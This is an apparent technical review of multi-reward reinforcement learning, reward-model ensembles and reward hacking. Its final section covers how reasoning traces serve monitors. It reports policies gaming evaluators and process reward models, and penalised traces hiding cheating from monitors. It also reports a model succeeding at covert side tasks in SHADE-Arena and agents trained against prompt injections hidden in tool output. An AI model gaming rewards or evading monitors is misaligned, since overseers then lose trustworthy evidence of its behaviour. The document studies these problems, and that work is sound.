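The tool-calling figures are averages over five training runs. GDPO's mathematics results look best on AIME. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in ten comparisons and less accurate in four, with one tie. It kept more responses under the length limit in all fifteen. On AIME, both methods traded accuracy for brevity, leaving all three models less accurate than before training.

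The third task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter model. When the rewards were for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO's pass rates on four benchmarks were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward, for code without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

Dropping the division by the standard deviation would also give groups A and B different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller tool-calling model. The policy learned to make correct calls about as well as the one trained with GRPO, but none of its responses had the correct format.

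### When the weight cancels out

In groups where every answer is right, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight of a thinking reward, as it did with the gated reward and with the decaying weight in SophiaVL-R1. The algebra is short. In such a group, rollout i earns a constant c plus a weight a times its thinking score sᵢ. Subtracting the mean removes c. The standard deviation of the rewards is a times σₛ, the standard deviation of the thinking scores, so

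$$A_i = \frac{(c + a s_i) - (c + a\bar s)}{a\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Suppose the thinking scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2. A thinking score one standard deviation above the mean then adds about 0.04 to the advantage in a group where half the answers are right, but 1, or 25 times as much, in a group where all the answers are right. Groups with all the answers right become more common as the policy improves, so the thinking reward can gain influence late in training even while its weight is falling.

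Training software adds a small constant ε to the denominator, making it aσₛ + ε, so the weight does not quite cancel. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and the same spread of scores, the advantages would halve only if the weight fell to 0.00001. A much larger ε would make the weight matter again. With ε = 0.05, a trace one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage of 0.29 when the weight is 0.2 and 0.04 when it is 0.02.

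GDPO instead restores the effect by applying the weights after normalisation. Before the batch step, the same trace then gets 0.2 from its thinking score in every group. GRPO gives it far more than that when all the answers are right, but only a fifth as much when half of them are. Switching from GRPO to GDPO without changing the weight therefore strengthens the thinking reward in groups with both right and wrong answers.

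The order of the steps matters because the weight cancels in every group if the developer multiplies the raw thinking scores by it before normalising them. GDPO's batch step can also cancel the weight if every group in the batch has only right answers, because the standard deviation of the whole batch is then proportional to the weight.

A weight may have little effect even when normalisation does not cancel it. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward for DeepSeek-R1-7B from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. The share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 points with either method, and it rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Cancelling cannot fully explain this, because GDPO's weights do not cancel in most batches. The researchers' explanation is that keeping a response short is much easier than solving a competition problem. In the training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter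 model, the policy earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this condition, accuracy on AIME after training rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO, which is higher than before training, and from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO. The share of responses over the length limit also rose, to 12.3% with GDPO and 29.2% with GRPO. Lowering the weight of the length reward now steadily relaxed the limit, as intended.

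### Correlated rewards

Rewards that measure different things can still rise and fall together. A program has to run before it can pass its tests, so a reward for running and a reward for passing partly overlap. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, a paper from September 2026, examine how this affects the update. They begin with a standard identity for the variance of a sum:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_l r_l\Big) = \sum_l \sum_m \operatorname{Cov}(r_l, r_m) = \sum_l \sum_m \sigma_l\,\sigma_m\,\rho_{lm}$$

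Here ρ is the correlation between two rewards within the group, from −1 to 1. GRPO divides the gap between a rollout's total reward and the group mean by the square root of this variance. Positive correlations increase the variance, so the same gap produces a smaller update, while negative correlations make the update larger. This adjustment is reasonable because a reward that repeats another adds little information.

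Each correlation counts in proportion to the scale of the two rewards, which is a problem when one reward varies much more than the others. In an example from the paper, two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.98, but the third varies much more widely and is almost unrelated to them. Its variance alone makes up 91% of the total, so the high correlation between the other two hardly affects the denominator.

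CorrGRPO keeps GRPO's numerator, including the weights, and replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_l (r_{l,i} - \bar r_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}}}$$

It excludes from the denominator any reward that does not vary within the group. In the example, the denominator falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so every advantage becomes 1.7 times as large.

CorrGRPO gives −0.5 and +0.5 for both group A and group B. Correctness and format are perfectly correlated in group B, so the larger denominator cancels the wider gap in the totals. GDPO treats the second reward as a further achievement, whereas CorrGRPO treats it as repetition. The correlation doesn't show which treatment is right, because any two rewards that vary across two rollouts have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. Estimates from four or eight rollouts are still very rough.

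CorrGRPO also keeps the weight of a thinking reward when every answer is right. The next table uses the same figures as before, with a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It assumes that thinking scores and correctness are uncorrelated and leaves out GDPO's batch step.

| Method | Advantage from a right answer, half the group right | Added by a thinking score one standard deviation above the mean, half right | The same, all right |
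|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| GDPO | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CorrGRPO | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming with seven rewards, including ones for valid syntax, passing every test, speed and similarity to a reference solution. They trained four Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Averaged over four benchmarks, CorrGRPO's pass rate was 0.8 to 4.2 points higher than GRPO's. On the 228 test problems from the training collection, the largest model solved 55 with CorrGRPO and 36 with GRPO. GDPO's average was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at three of the four sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest, so GDPO's advantage does not hold for every set of rewards.

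On tool calling, CorrGRPO averaged 1.8 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO for three models. The researchers also trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of such attacks that they did not use for training, 8.8% to 13.9% of attacks succeeded against agents trained with GRPO and 5.5% to 8.0% against those trained with CorrGRPO. On AgentDojo, the benchmark used for training, a combined score for usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for the smallest model but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for the newest.

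Correlations probably don't explain these gains. CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it never changes which rollouts an update favors. It changes only how much each prompt counts and how strong the rewards are relative to the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The agents were trained with two equally weighted rewards of 0 or 1 and four rollouts per task. With those settings, the formulas make CorrGRPO's advantages 0.50 to 0.58 times GRPO's in every group with nonzero advantages. The method then does little more than halve GRPO's advantages, which makes the drift penalty relatively stronger.

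In the programming runs, the small reward weights shrink the advantages even more, to less than a third of GRPO's whenever no two rewards are negatively correlated. To test whether using the correlations helps, one could run GRPO with its advantages scaled down by the same average amount. When Hu and colleagues added their correction to GDPO, the average pass rate fell from 48.9% to 48.2%.

### Scoring several dimensions of reasoning

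A thinking reward can itself combine several qualities. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;answer&gt; to &lt;think&gt;*, replace a single score for the trace with three:

- Confidence is how probable the policy finds its own reasoning and answer.
- Relevance is how well the reasoning fits the question and any supplied documents, and how well it supports the answer. A ranking model with 8 billion parameters supplies this score.
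- Coherence is the logical consistency and general quality of the text, as scored by a reward model with 70 billion parameters.

They normalise each score separately within the group, as GDPO later did, and add the results with weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, chosen by a search on validation data.

The researchers first used the scores to select among the policy's answers on RewardBench 2, where it has to judge which response to a prompt is better. A randomly selected answer from Llama-3.1-8B was right 67.2% of the time. Selecting by confidence alone gave 65.4%, by relevance alone 72.3%, by coherence alone 78.55%, and by all three together 78.57%. For a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, coherence alone did slightly better than all three together. Nearly all the benefit in selection therefore came from the coherence score, which the 70-billion-parameter reward model provides.

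The other dimensions mattered more in training. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring of 20 responses and trained the policy to prefer the higher-scoring one, without checking whether either answer was right. They then repeated the training with each dimension alone. The table shows the average result (%) over the paper's 19 benchmarks, which cover code, mathematics, science, logic and question answering.

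| Training signal | Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 54.2 | 68.5 |
| Confidence | 44.4 | 54.5 | 68.2 |
| Relevance | 40.9 | 51.5 | 70.0 |
| Coherence | 47.4 | 55.8 | 69.4 |
| All three | 49.4 | 57.2 | 70.9 |

The combined reward beat the best single reward by 0.9 to 2.0 points. Relevance was the best single reward for Qwen3-8B but harmed both Llama models. On DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, rewarding relevance alone cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 56.9% to 27.6%. A reward that sounds sensible can therefore do harm when used alone, and its effect on one model does not reliably predict its effect on another.

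Wang and colleagues also trained with GRPO, adding the thinking advantage to the usual outcome advantage. This raised the average score on the same benchmarks by 1.2 to 2.0 points over the outcome reward alone. Qwen3-8B trained on the thinking reward alone reached only 72.8% accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests comparisons of responses, compared with 85.6% for the outcome reward and 83.5% for the combination. This is surprising because the training prompts were comparisons of the same kind. An outcome reward may therefore be most needed for the task used in training.

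### More criteria, more models or better normalisation?

Better normalisation has the most direct support, but mainly for rewards that behave very differently from one another. Extra criteria change which qualities improve, but the experiments with several criteria do not show whether extra models help by themselves. Wang and colleagues changed the criteria, models and normalisation together, giving each dimension its own scorer and normalisation. Their gain over coherence alone could come from having three criteria, or from having three scorers with different weaknesses. Separating these effects would require a version in which the 70-billion-parameter model scores all three dimensions, and a second version that adds the raw scores before normalising them.

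An experiment on image captions comes closer. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with three rewards: the share of a caption's statements that are correct, the share of a reference caption's content that the model's caption covers, and the quality of the writing. They changed the normalisation while keeping the rewards, then removed the rewards one at a time. DCScore measures correctness and coverage, CaptionQA measures how well a caption helps to answer questions about the image, and CapArena measures which captions a judge prefers.

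| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Three rewards, normalised separately | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |
| Three rewards, added before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Without correctness | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 |
| Without coverage | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 |
| Without writing quality | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 |

Training on the same three rewards helped the model when each reward was normalised before adding, but harmed it when the rewards were added first. The policy trained on the plain sum wrote captions about a quarter shorter than before training, perhaps because saying less is an easy way to avoid false statements. Ye and colleagues explain the failure by proving that GRPO cannot distinguish rollouts whose rewards have the same total. But a weighted sum is supposed to treat such rollouts as equal, so the proof does not show that GRPO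 optimises the sum badly. Separate normalisation may have helped by balancing rewards with different spreads, which better weights might also have done.

Removing the reward for writing made the captions almost twice as long and raised their scores on DCScore and CaptionQA, but the judge rated them far lower. The reward for coverage added almost nothing to either score. A new criterion is therefore worth adding if the developer values that quality for its own sake, but it may lower the scores for other qualities.

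Normalising each reward separately usually improves results less than it did in the caption experiment. Zhu, Su and Liu trained a 2-billion-parameter model to identify aircraft, flowers and cars from photographs (*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, 2026). When they rewarded only format and correct answers, normalising the two rewards separately raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 points.

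Zhu and colleagues then added rewards one by one, without changing the normalisation. A reward for keeping the reasoning very short raised accuracy on aircraft from 76.3% to 78.5%. Adding a larger model's grade for the answer lowered this to 77.5%, while adding a measure of the answer's similarity to the correct label raised it to 79.0%. With both, accuracy was 79.3%. On pets, adding only the grade lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 85.7%, and adding only the similarity measure lowered it to 86.3%, but adding both raised it to 88.6%. Both rewards judge whether the answer is correct, so the combined gain may come from each partly correcting the other's mistakes.

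## Using several reward models for the same judgement

An ensemble combines several reward models' scores for the same quality so that the other scores can offset one model's mistake. Its value depends on how often the models make the same mistake. Suppose three models each overrate one bad response in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will overrate only one bad response in a thousand. But if they all overrate the same responses, the figure is still one in ten.

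### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. The mean is the average of the scores, and the worst case is the lowest score. The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. If k models give a response the scores R₁ to R_k, with mean R̄, the reward is

$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

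where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies the rules to two responses to the same prompt, with λ = 0.5.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from three models | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 4.4 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| Worst case | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus penalty | 1.99 | 0.99 |

The third model probably overrates response B. The mean favors B because that one high score outweighs the two moderate scores. The other two rules favor A, but they would also favor A if B were excellent and the first two models had missed its merits.

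Using the lowest of several reward models' scores requires the scores to be on a common scale. Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, and adding 3 to a model's scores for every response to a prompt doesn't change its preferences between them. But it could prevent that model from ever giving the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore trained their reward models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero. Using the mean avoids this problem because the shift raises the average equally for every response to the prompt.

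ZeroGUI, a method for agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses a yes-or-no version of the worst case. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), it queries a judge several times about screenshots of an attempt and accepts the attempt only if every verdict is positive. This reduces false approvals that occur by chance, but it doesn't remove a bias that affects every query.

### An experiment with a simulated truth

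Human ratings of every response would have cost too much, so Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as their measure of true quality. It labelled the better response in each of 46,000 pairs, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels, mostly with 44 million parameters. The five models in an ensemble learned from the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed.

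They first used the ensembles to select the best of up to 12,500 responses. With clean labels, all three rules gave a true score up to about 30% higher than single reward models did on average. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, but the mean overoptimized, so selecting from more responses lowered the true score beyond some point. The worst case and the disagreement penalty avoided this.

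In PPO training, those two rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the initial policy eliminated it. A policy trained on a single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered its final score. With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that only some members overrated. In most cases, five members did about as well as four.

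The design favors ensembles in one respect, because the labelling errors were random and so did not push all the members in the same direction. Human raters can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and every reward model trained on their labels may learn it.

### Separate pretraining and shared failures

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles of reward models trained on human labels. They pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully to users, and writing news summaries that agree with the source.

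The 25 models were almost equally accurate on responses like those in their training data. They differed much more when choosing the best of 16 Reddit summaries. Two reward models with 3 billion parameters chose the same summary 57% of the time if they shared their pretraining, and 40% of the time if they did not.

The next table gives the percentage of prompts on which the summary chosen as the best of 64 beat an ordinary one from the same policy, according to a larger reward model. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

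| Reward model | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 68.5 | 79.2 | 85.3 |
| Five models, shared pretraining | 70.0 | 81.4 | 87.3 |
| Five models, separate pretraining | 72.1 | 85.0 | 90.0 |

Separate pretraining added more than twice as much as separate fine-tuning at every size. It also helped in reinforcement learning. With reward models of 770 million parameters and the weakest drift penalty, the summarizing policy scored 2.04 with separate pretraining, 1.56 with shared pretraining and 1.43 with a single model.

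The larger reward model that produced these scores was trained on the same human labels as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. As a check, the researchers used PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on those labels. The ensembles again did better than single models, but this evaluation showed more reward hacking than the first.

The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst case was generally weaker. Coste and colleagues got different results with noisy labels. One explanation is that reversed labels and tiny reward models produce large individual mistakes, which the worst case can filter out. In the Reddit task, the more cautious rules did slightly better than the mean for the smallest models, which fits this explanation.

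None of the rules can filter out a mistake that all the members make. Eisenstein and colleagues found the effects of several such mistakes in policies trained with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. About 8% of the helpful replies in the human data contained a list, but after training about half of the policy's replies did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid false statements.

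The human raters had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. The raters had shown no preference for lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models agree too often on text far from their training data because they all extrapolate the same way. Training moves the policy towards such text, so the reward models can stop disagreeing where their disagreement would be most useful as a warning.

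### Cheaper ensembles

Running several reward models on every rollout takes a lot of compute. WARM, a method from 2024, averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into one, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. The result only approximates an ensemble, since averaging weights is not the same as averaging outputs. Averaging also works best when the models started from the same pretrained weights, because separately pretrained networks can store similar features in different places. Eisenstein and colleagues note that WARM covers only ensembles whose members differ in fine-tuning. It therefore lacks the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most in their experiments.

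In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2025) create the diversity inside one model. They copy parts of a network eight times to make one "expert" that is always active and seven that the model uses selectively. After training on preference data, they merge the experts into a network of the original size. The table gives the resource use they measured for a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

| Method | Training time | Time to score a batch |
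|---|---|---|
| One reward model | about 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | about 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| UMM-RM | about 2 hours | 382 ms |

GPT-4.1 nano compared responses from policies trained with each method. The best version of UMM-RM won 22.0% of its comparisons with the mean of the ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. Another version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The merged model thus seems roughly as good as the ensemble, with a quarter of the scoring time. Some reward hacking remained, since the true score, as measured by a larger reward model, still fell after its peak. All these reward models were weak. On a standard test of helpfulness preferences, the ensemble's mean was right 55.0% of the time and the best UMM-RM 57.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

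Fu and Xue describe other ways to save compute, such as giving one network several output layers or adding small trainable modules to a shared network. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains one compact judge to imitate the deliberation of a panel. These designs all save compute by sharing components or training, which also makes shared errors more likely.

### How many judges an ensemble is worth

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze shared errors mathematically. Suppose J judges score a response and their errors all have variance σ². If the average correlation between the errors of two judges is c, the error of the mean score has variance

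$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,c\right)$$

With independent judges, c is 0 and the variance is σ²/J. Setting σ² divided by an effective number of judges equal to the expression above gives

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,c}$$

Five judges with c = 0.5 therefore count as about 1.67 independent judges. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/c, so judges with c = 0.5 never count as more than 2 independent ones, however many are used.

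| Correlation of errors | 2 judges | 5 judges | 20 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 | none |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reducing the correlation between judges usually helps more than adding judges. Five judges with c = 0.25 are worth more independent votes than any number of judges with c = 0.5. But using models from different companies may not reduce the correlation enough. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier analysis in which the verdicts of nine leading language models from seven families were worth about two independent votes. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

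*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training on the mean. If the n reward models are unbiased, the gap between the policy's expected true reward and the best attainable value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as many models. If the models share a bias, adding more only brings the policy closer to the one that is best under the biased reward.

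### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

Judges can agree on a reward and all be wrong. Suppose three judges give a response 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9. The true quality might be 3, with errors of 0, 0.1 and −0.1, or it might be 0, with errors of 3.0, 3.1 and 2.9. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything calculated from them is also the same, including the mean, the minimum and the disagreement.

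Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Write the score of judge j as r_j = q + e_j, where q is the true quality and e_j is the judge's error. For any number h,

$$r_j = (q + h) + (e_j - h)$$

If each reward model's score is the quality q plus an error, the scores would be the same if the quality were q + h and every error were lower by h. Adding more reward models does not help, because their errors can all be shifted in the same way. Only information from outside the ensemble, or an assumption about its errors, can rule out one of the explanations.

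Low disagreement can even accompany high risk. If the judges have no constant biases on the prompt, the expected variance among their scores is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-c)$$

The disagreement and the variance of the ensemble's error add up to σ². For a given σ², any increase in correlation therefore lowers the disagreement and raises the error variance by the same amount. With five judges and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2. With c = 0.9, the disagreement is 0.08 and the error variance is 0.92. Disagreement would also be low if all the judges were accurate, so the scores alone are not enough to tell accurate judges from judges with correlated errors.

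A disagreement penalty protects against mistakes that only some judges make. A policy can still avoid the penalty by writing responses that all the judges overrate.

The outside check has to be reliable too. Researchers often measure judges' errors by comparing their scores with those of a stronger judge. But whenever the stronger judge scores a response too low, all the others appear to have scored it too high, so its random errors look like an error they share. For example, four judges with error variance 1 and error correlation c = 0.5 count as 1.6 independent judges, but if the stronger judge also has error variance 1, they appear to count as only 1.23.

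Comparing with two outside judges removes this distortion if the judges' errors are unrelated, but such a pair may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families. The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite responses. An exact check is a better reference when the answer can be checked that way.

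### Searching for the remaining error

An ensemble's remaining error matters more when a developer selects from more candidates. If K responses compete and the highest mean score wins, the winner is likely to be one that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from any constant bias on the prompt, the average overstatement of the winner's quality is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln K}{J_{\text{eff}}}}$$

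provided that very large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With σ = 1 and 32 candidates, the limit is 2.63 for one judge and 2.04 for five judges with c = 0.5. For those five judges, the limit reaches 2.63 again at about 320 candidates. Searching ten times as widely can therefore cancel the protection from four extra judges.

The theorem covers selection from a finite set of candidates. It also allows candidates that depend on earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same statistical limits. Reinforcement learning can break that condition, because updates make overrated kinds of response more common.

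Afrin and Shihab tested real reward models, measuring their errors against a reference reward model from a separate family. For each of two small generators, four judges from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The true number may be somewhat higher, since noise in the reference looks like error the judges share. With 32 candidates, the four judges together overstated the winner's quality by 0.80 and 0.69 for the two generators, compared with 1.19 and 1.27 for one judge. They improved the choice of winner less, narrowing the quality gap between the winner and the best available candidate from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

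A second test used the correct answers to GSM8K problems. A very small model wrote 32 solutions per problem, and Afrin and Shihab tried every combination of five judges to choose among them. With all five, the share of problems where the chosen answer was correct was 2.8 percentage points higher than with the average single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8).

They also compared rules for combining the five judges on 120 problems, 44 of which had at least one correct solution. The mean selected a correct solution 12 times. The worst case, the disagreement penalty and a rule that weighted judges by the correlations of their errors each did so 13 times, and the judge that had done best on separate problems did so 9 times. No rule was reliably better than the mean. The generator solved only about 3% of its attempts, so these results are weak evidence about stronger models. The rules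 were also used only to select solutions, not to train a model.

### Ensembles that score reasoning in training

No published experiment appears to compare training with one thinking-reward model to training with several that score the same quality of a reasoning trace. The expected benefit of using several is inferred from experiments that scored whole responses. The closest direct evidence, from judges that read the reasoning but scored something else, is discouraging.

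Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K without showing it any correct answers. The current policy also served as the evaluator. It read the full solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result with a verifier. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be right.

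Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found phrases to which most of the evaluators gave high rewards.

The ensemble did not prevent the collapse, even though two features of its design should have helped. The four models came from different developers, so they differed in much more than a pretraining seed. Averaging logarithms also gives extra weight to an evaluator whose probability is much lower than the others'. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.29. However, the evaluators were small models, and a question about the answer may be easier to exploit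 than detailed criteria for the reasoning.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, reports a similar problem with a PRM that scored an agent's actions in a text game about household tasks. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while its process reward kept rising. Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, hoping to reveal the problem, but their scores all rose during training. Choudhury gives no figures for this attempt and did not train an agent on the combined scores.

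A likely reason is that PRMs trained on similar labels develop similar weaknesses. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared two PRMs built from the same model and dataset, one trained with ordinary step labels and one without. Policies exploited the first by writing no reasoning steps and the second by stopping after one step. With a third PRM, trained by the first method on labels produced by the second PRM, policies no longer skipped the reasoning steps. The type of reward hacking evidently depended more on the labels than on the training method.

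The same risk applies to thinking rewards. The scorers in SophiaVL-R1 and in the gated method of Zhang and colleagues each learned from the judgments of one larger model. Five copies of either scorer, trained with different seeds, would probably differ in minor ways and share the larger model's preferences. Labels from several unrelated judges, or from experts, should help more than extra seeds, though this is untested for reasoning traces.

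### What else the compute could buy

In a rough comparison based on the summary experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, one larger reward model did at least as well as an ensemble of similar or greater total size. Five separately pretrained models with 770 million parameters each (3.85 billion in total) won 85.0% of comparisons, while one model with 3 billion parameters won 85.3%. Five models with 220 million parameters each (1.1 billion in total) won 72.1%, while one model with 770 million won 79.2%. An ensemble makes more sense when no larger pretrained model is available, or when the developer already uses the largest practical one. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles and larger reward models brought separate gains, which a developer can combine.

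A more accurate reward model is not always harder to exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems against seven judges that compared its answers with a reference answer. They first fine-tuned the policy to produce some worthless answers that certain judges accept. One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers, but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that this judge was fine-tuned from was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in only one of three such runs.

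Lyu and colleagues explain the difference by multiplying how often the policy produces a kind of worthless answer by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs where the policy exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. Adding a judge and requiring unanimous approval would lower the acceptance rate only if the new judge rejects answers that the others accept. A single well-trained judge can also keep the rate low. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters, built to compare answers, accepted each kind of worthless answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it.

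Exact answers can help even when they are scarce. Rentschler and Roberts gave their single evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the training prompts, and accuracy stayed stable in long training. With correct answers on only 1% of prompts, accuracy declined slightly but did not collapse. Adding three more evaluators had not kept accuracy stable, and it required running three extra models on every solution. A developer with even a few reliable answers is probably better off using them before adding evaluators. However, a policy could still reach correct answers through poor reasoning.

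For tasks without correct answers, such as creative writing, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) keeps a single reward model and adds penalties during training. A language model periodically reads the policy's rollouts, looks for bad behavior that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for it. A judge then applies the penalties to every rollout. In clinical counseling and creative writing, the penalties allowed longer training and gave better results on outside benchmarks than the reward model alone. They also suppressed bad patterns that had spread into the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score directly.

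## Rewarded reasoning as evidence for human overseers

Developers also read reasoning traces to check whether a model is misbehaving. If a policy cheats on a programming task by tampering with the tests, its trace may contain the plan in plain words, while a person could need hours to find the trick in the code. Nobody can read every trace, so a second language model, called a monitor, usually reads them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes monitoring as one layer of the company's safeguards, alongside safety training, behavioral testing and code review.

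The main safety objection to thinking rewards is that they may make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence for human overseers. When the reward depends only on the answer, training favors whatever text helps the policy reach a good answer. When a scorer also grades the trace, training also favors text that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the policy is about to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing traces for signs of misconduct reduced cheating, but the monitor could not detect almost all of the cheating that remained.

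### What developers have decided

In August 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company put no direct optimization pressure on either model's reasoning traces, so that other developers could monitor the traces and researchers could study them. As a result, the traces may contain false statements or language that breaks OpenAI's content rules, so the card advises developers to filter or summarize them before showing them to users.

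OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect unrewarded traces to be informative. The policy loses no reward by writing down an unwelcome thought, and training favors traces containing the thinking that leads to a good answer. OpenAI tested this with 13 evaluations, each measuring whether a monitor could predict some property of a model's behavior. In almost every setting, reading traces worked much better than reading only actions and final answers. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably make traces harder to monitor, though they are weak evidence about much larger runs.

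OpenAI recommends against strong pressure on traces but does not rule out light pressure, which it reports can make models both more capable and better behaved. It worries that developers would find it hard to tell when light pressure had become too strong.

Anthropic also has a policy of not training against monitors that read traces, but it relies on traces less. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it expresses little confidence that any leading model's trace gives a complete account of the model's reasoning. It makes the narrower claim that if a topic doesn't appear legibly in the trace, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it.

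### When graders saw the traces by accident

The same report disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to office work, tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

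Anthropic does not know whether the error changed the model's reasoning. Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems just as well when a paraphrase replaced its trace, which suggests that the wording carried no hidden information on those problems. But in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed, Mythos Preview's success rate with long traces was about 3.8%, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error is one of several possible causes of this difference.

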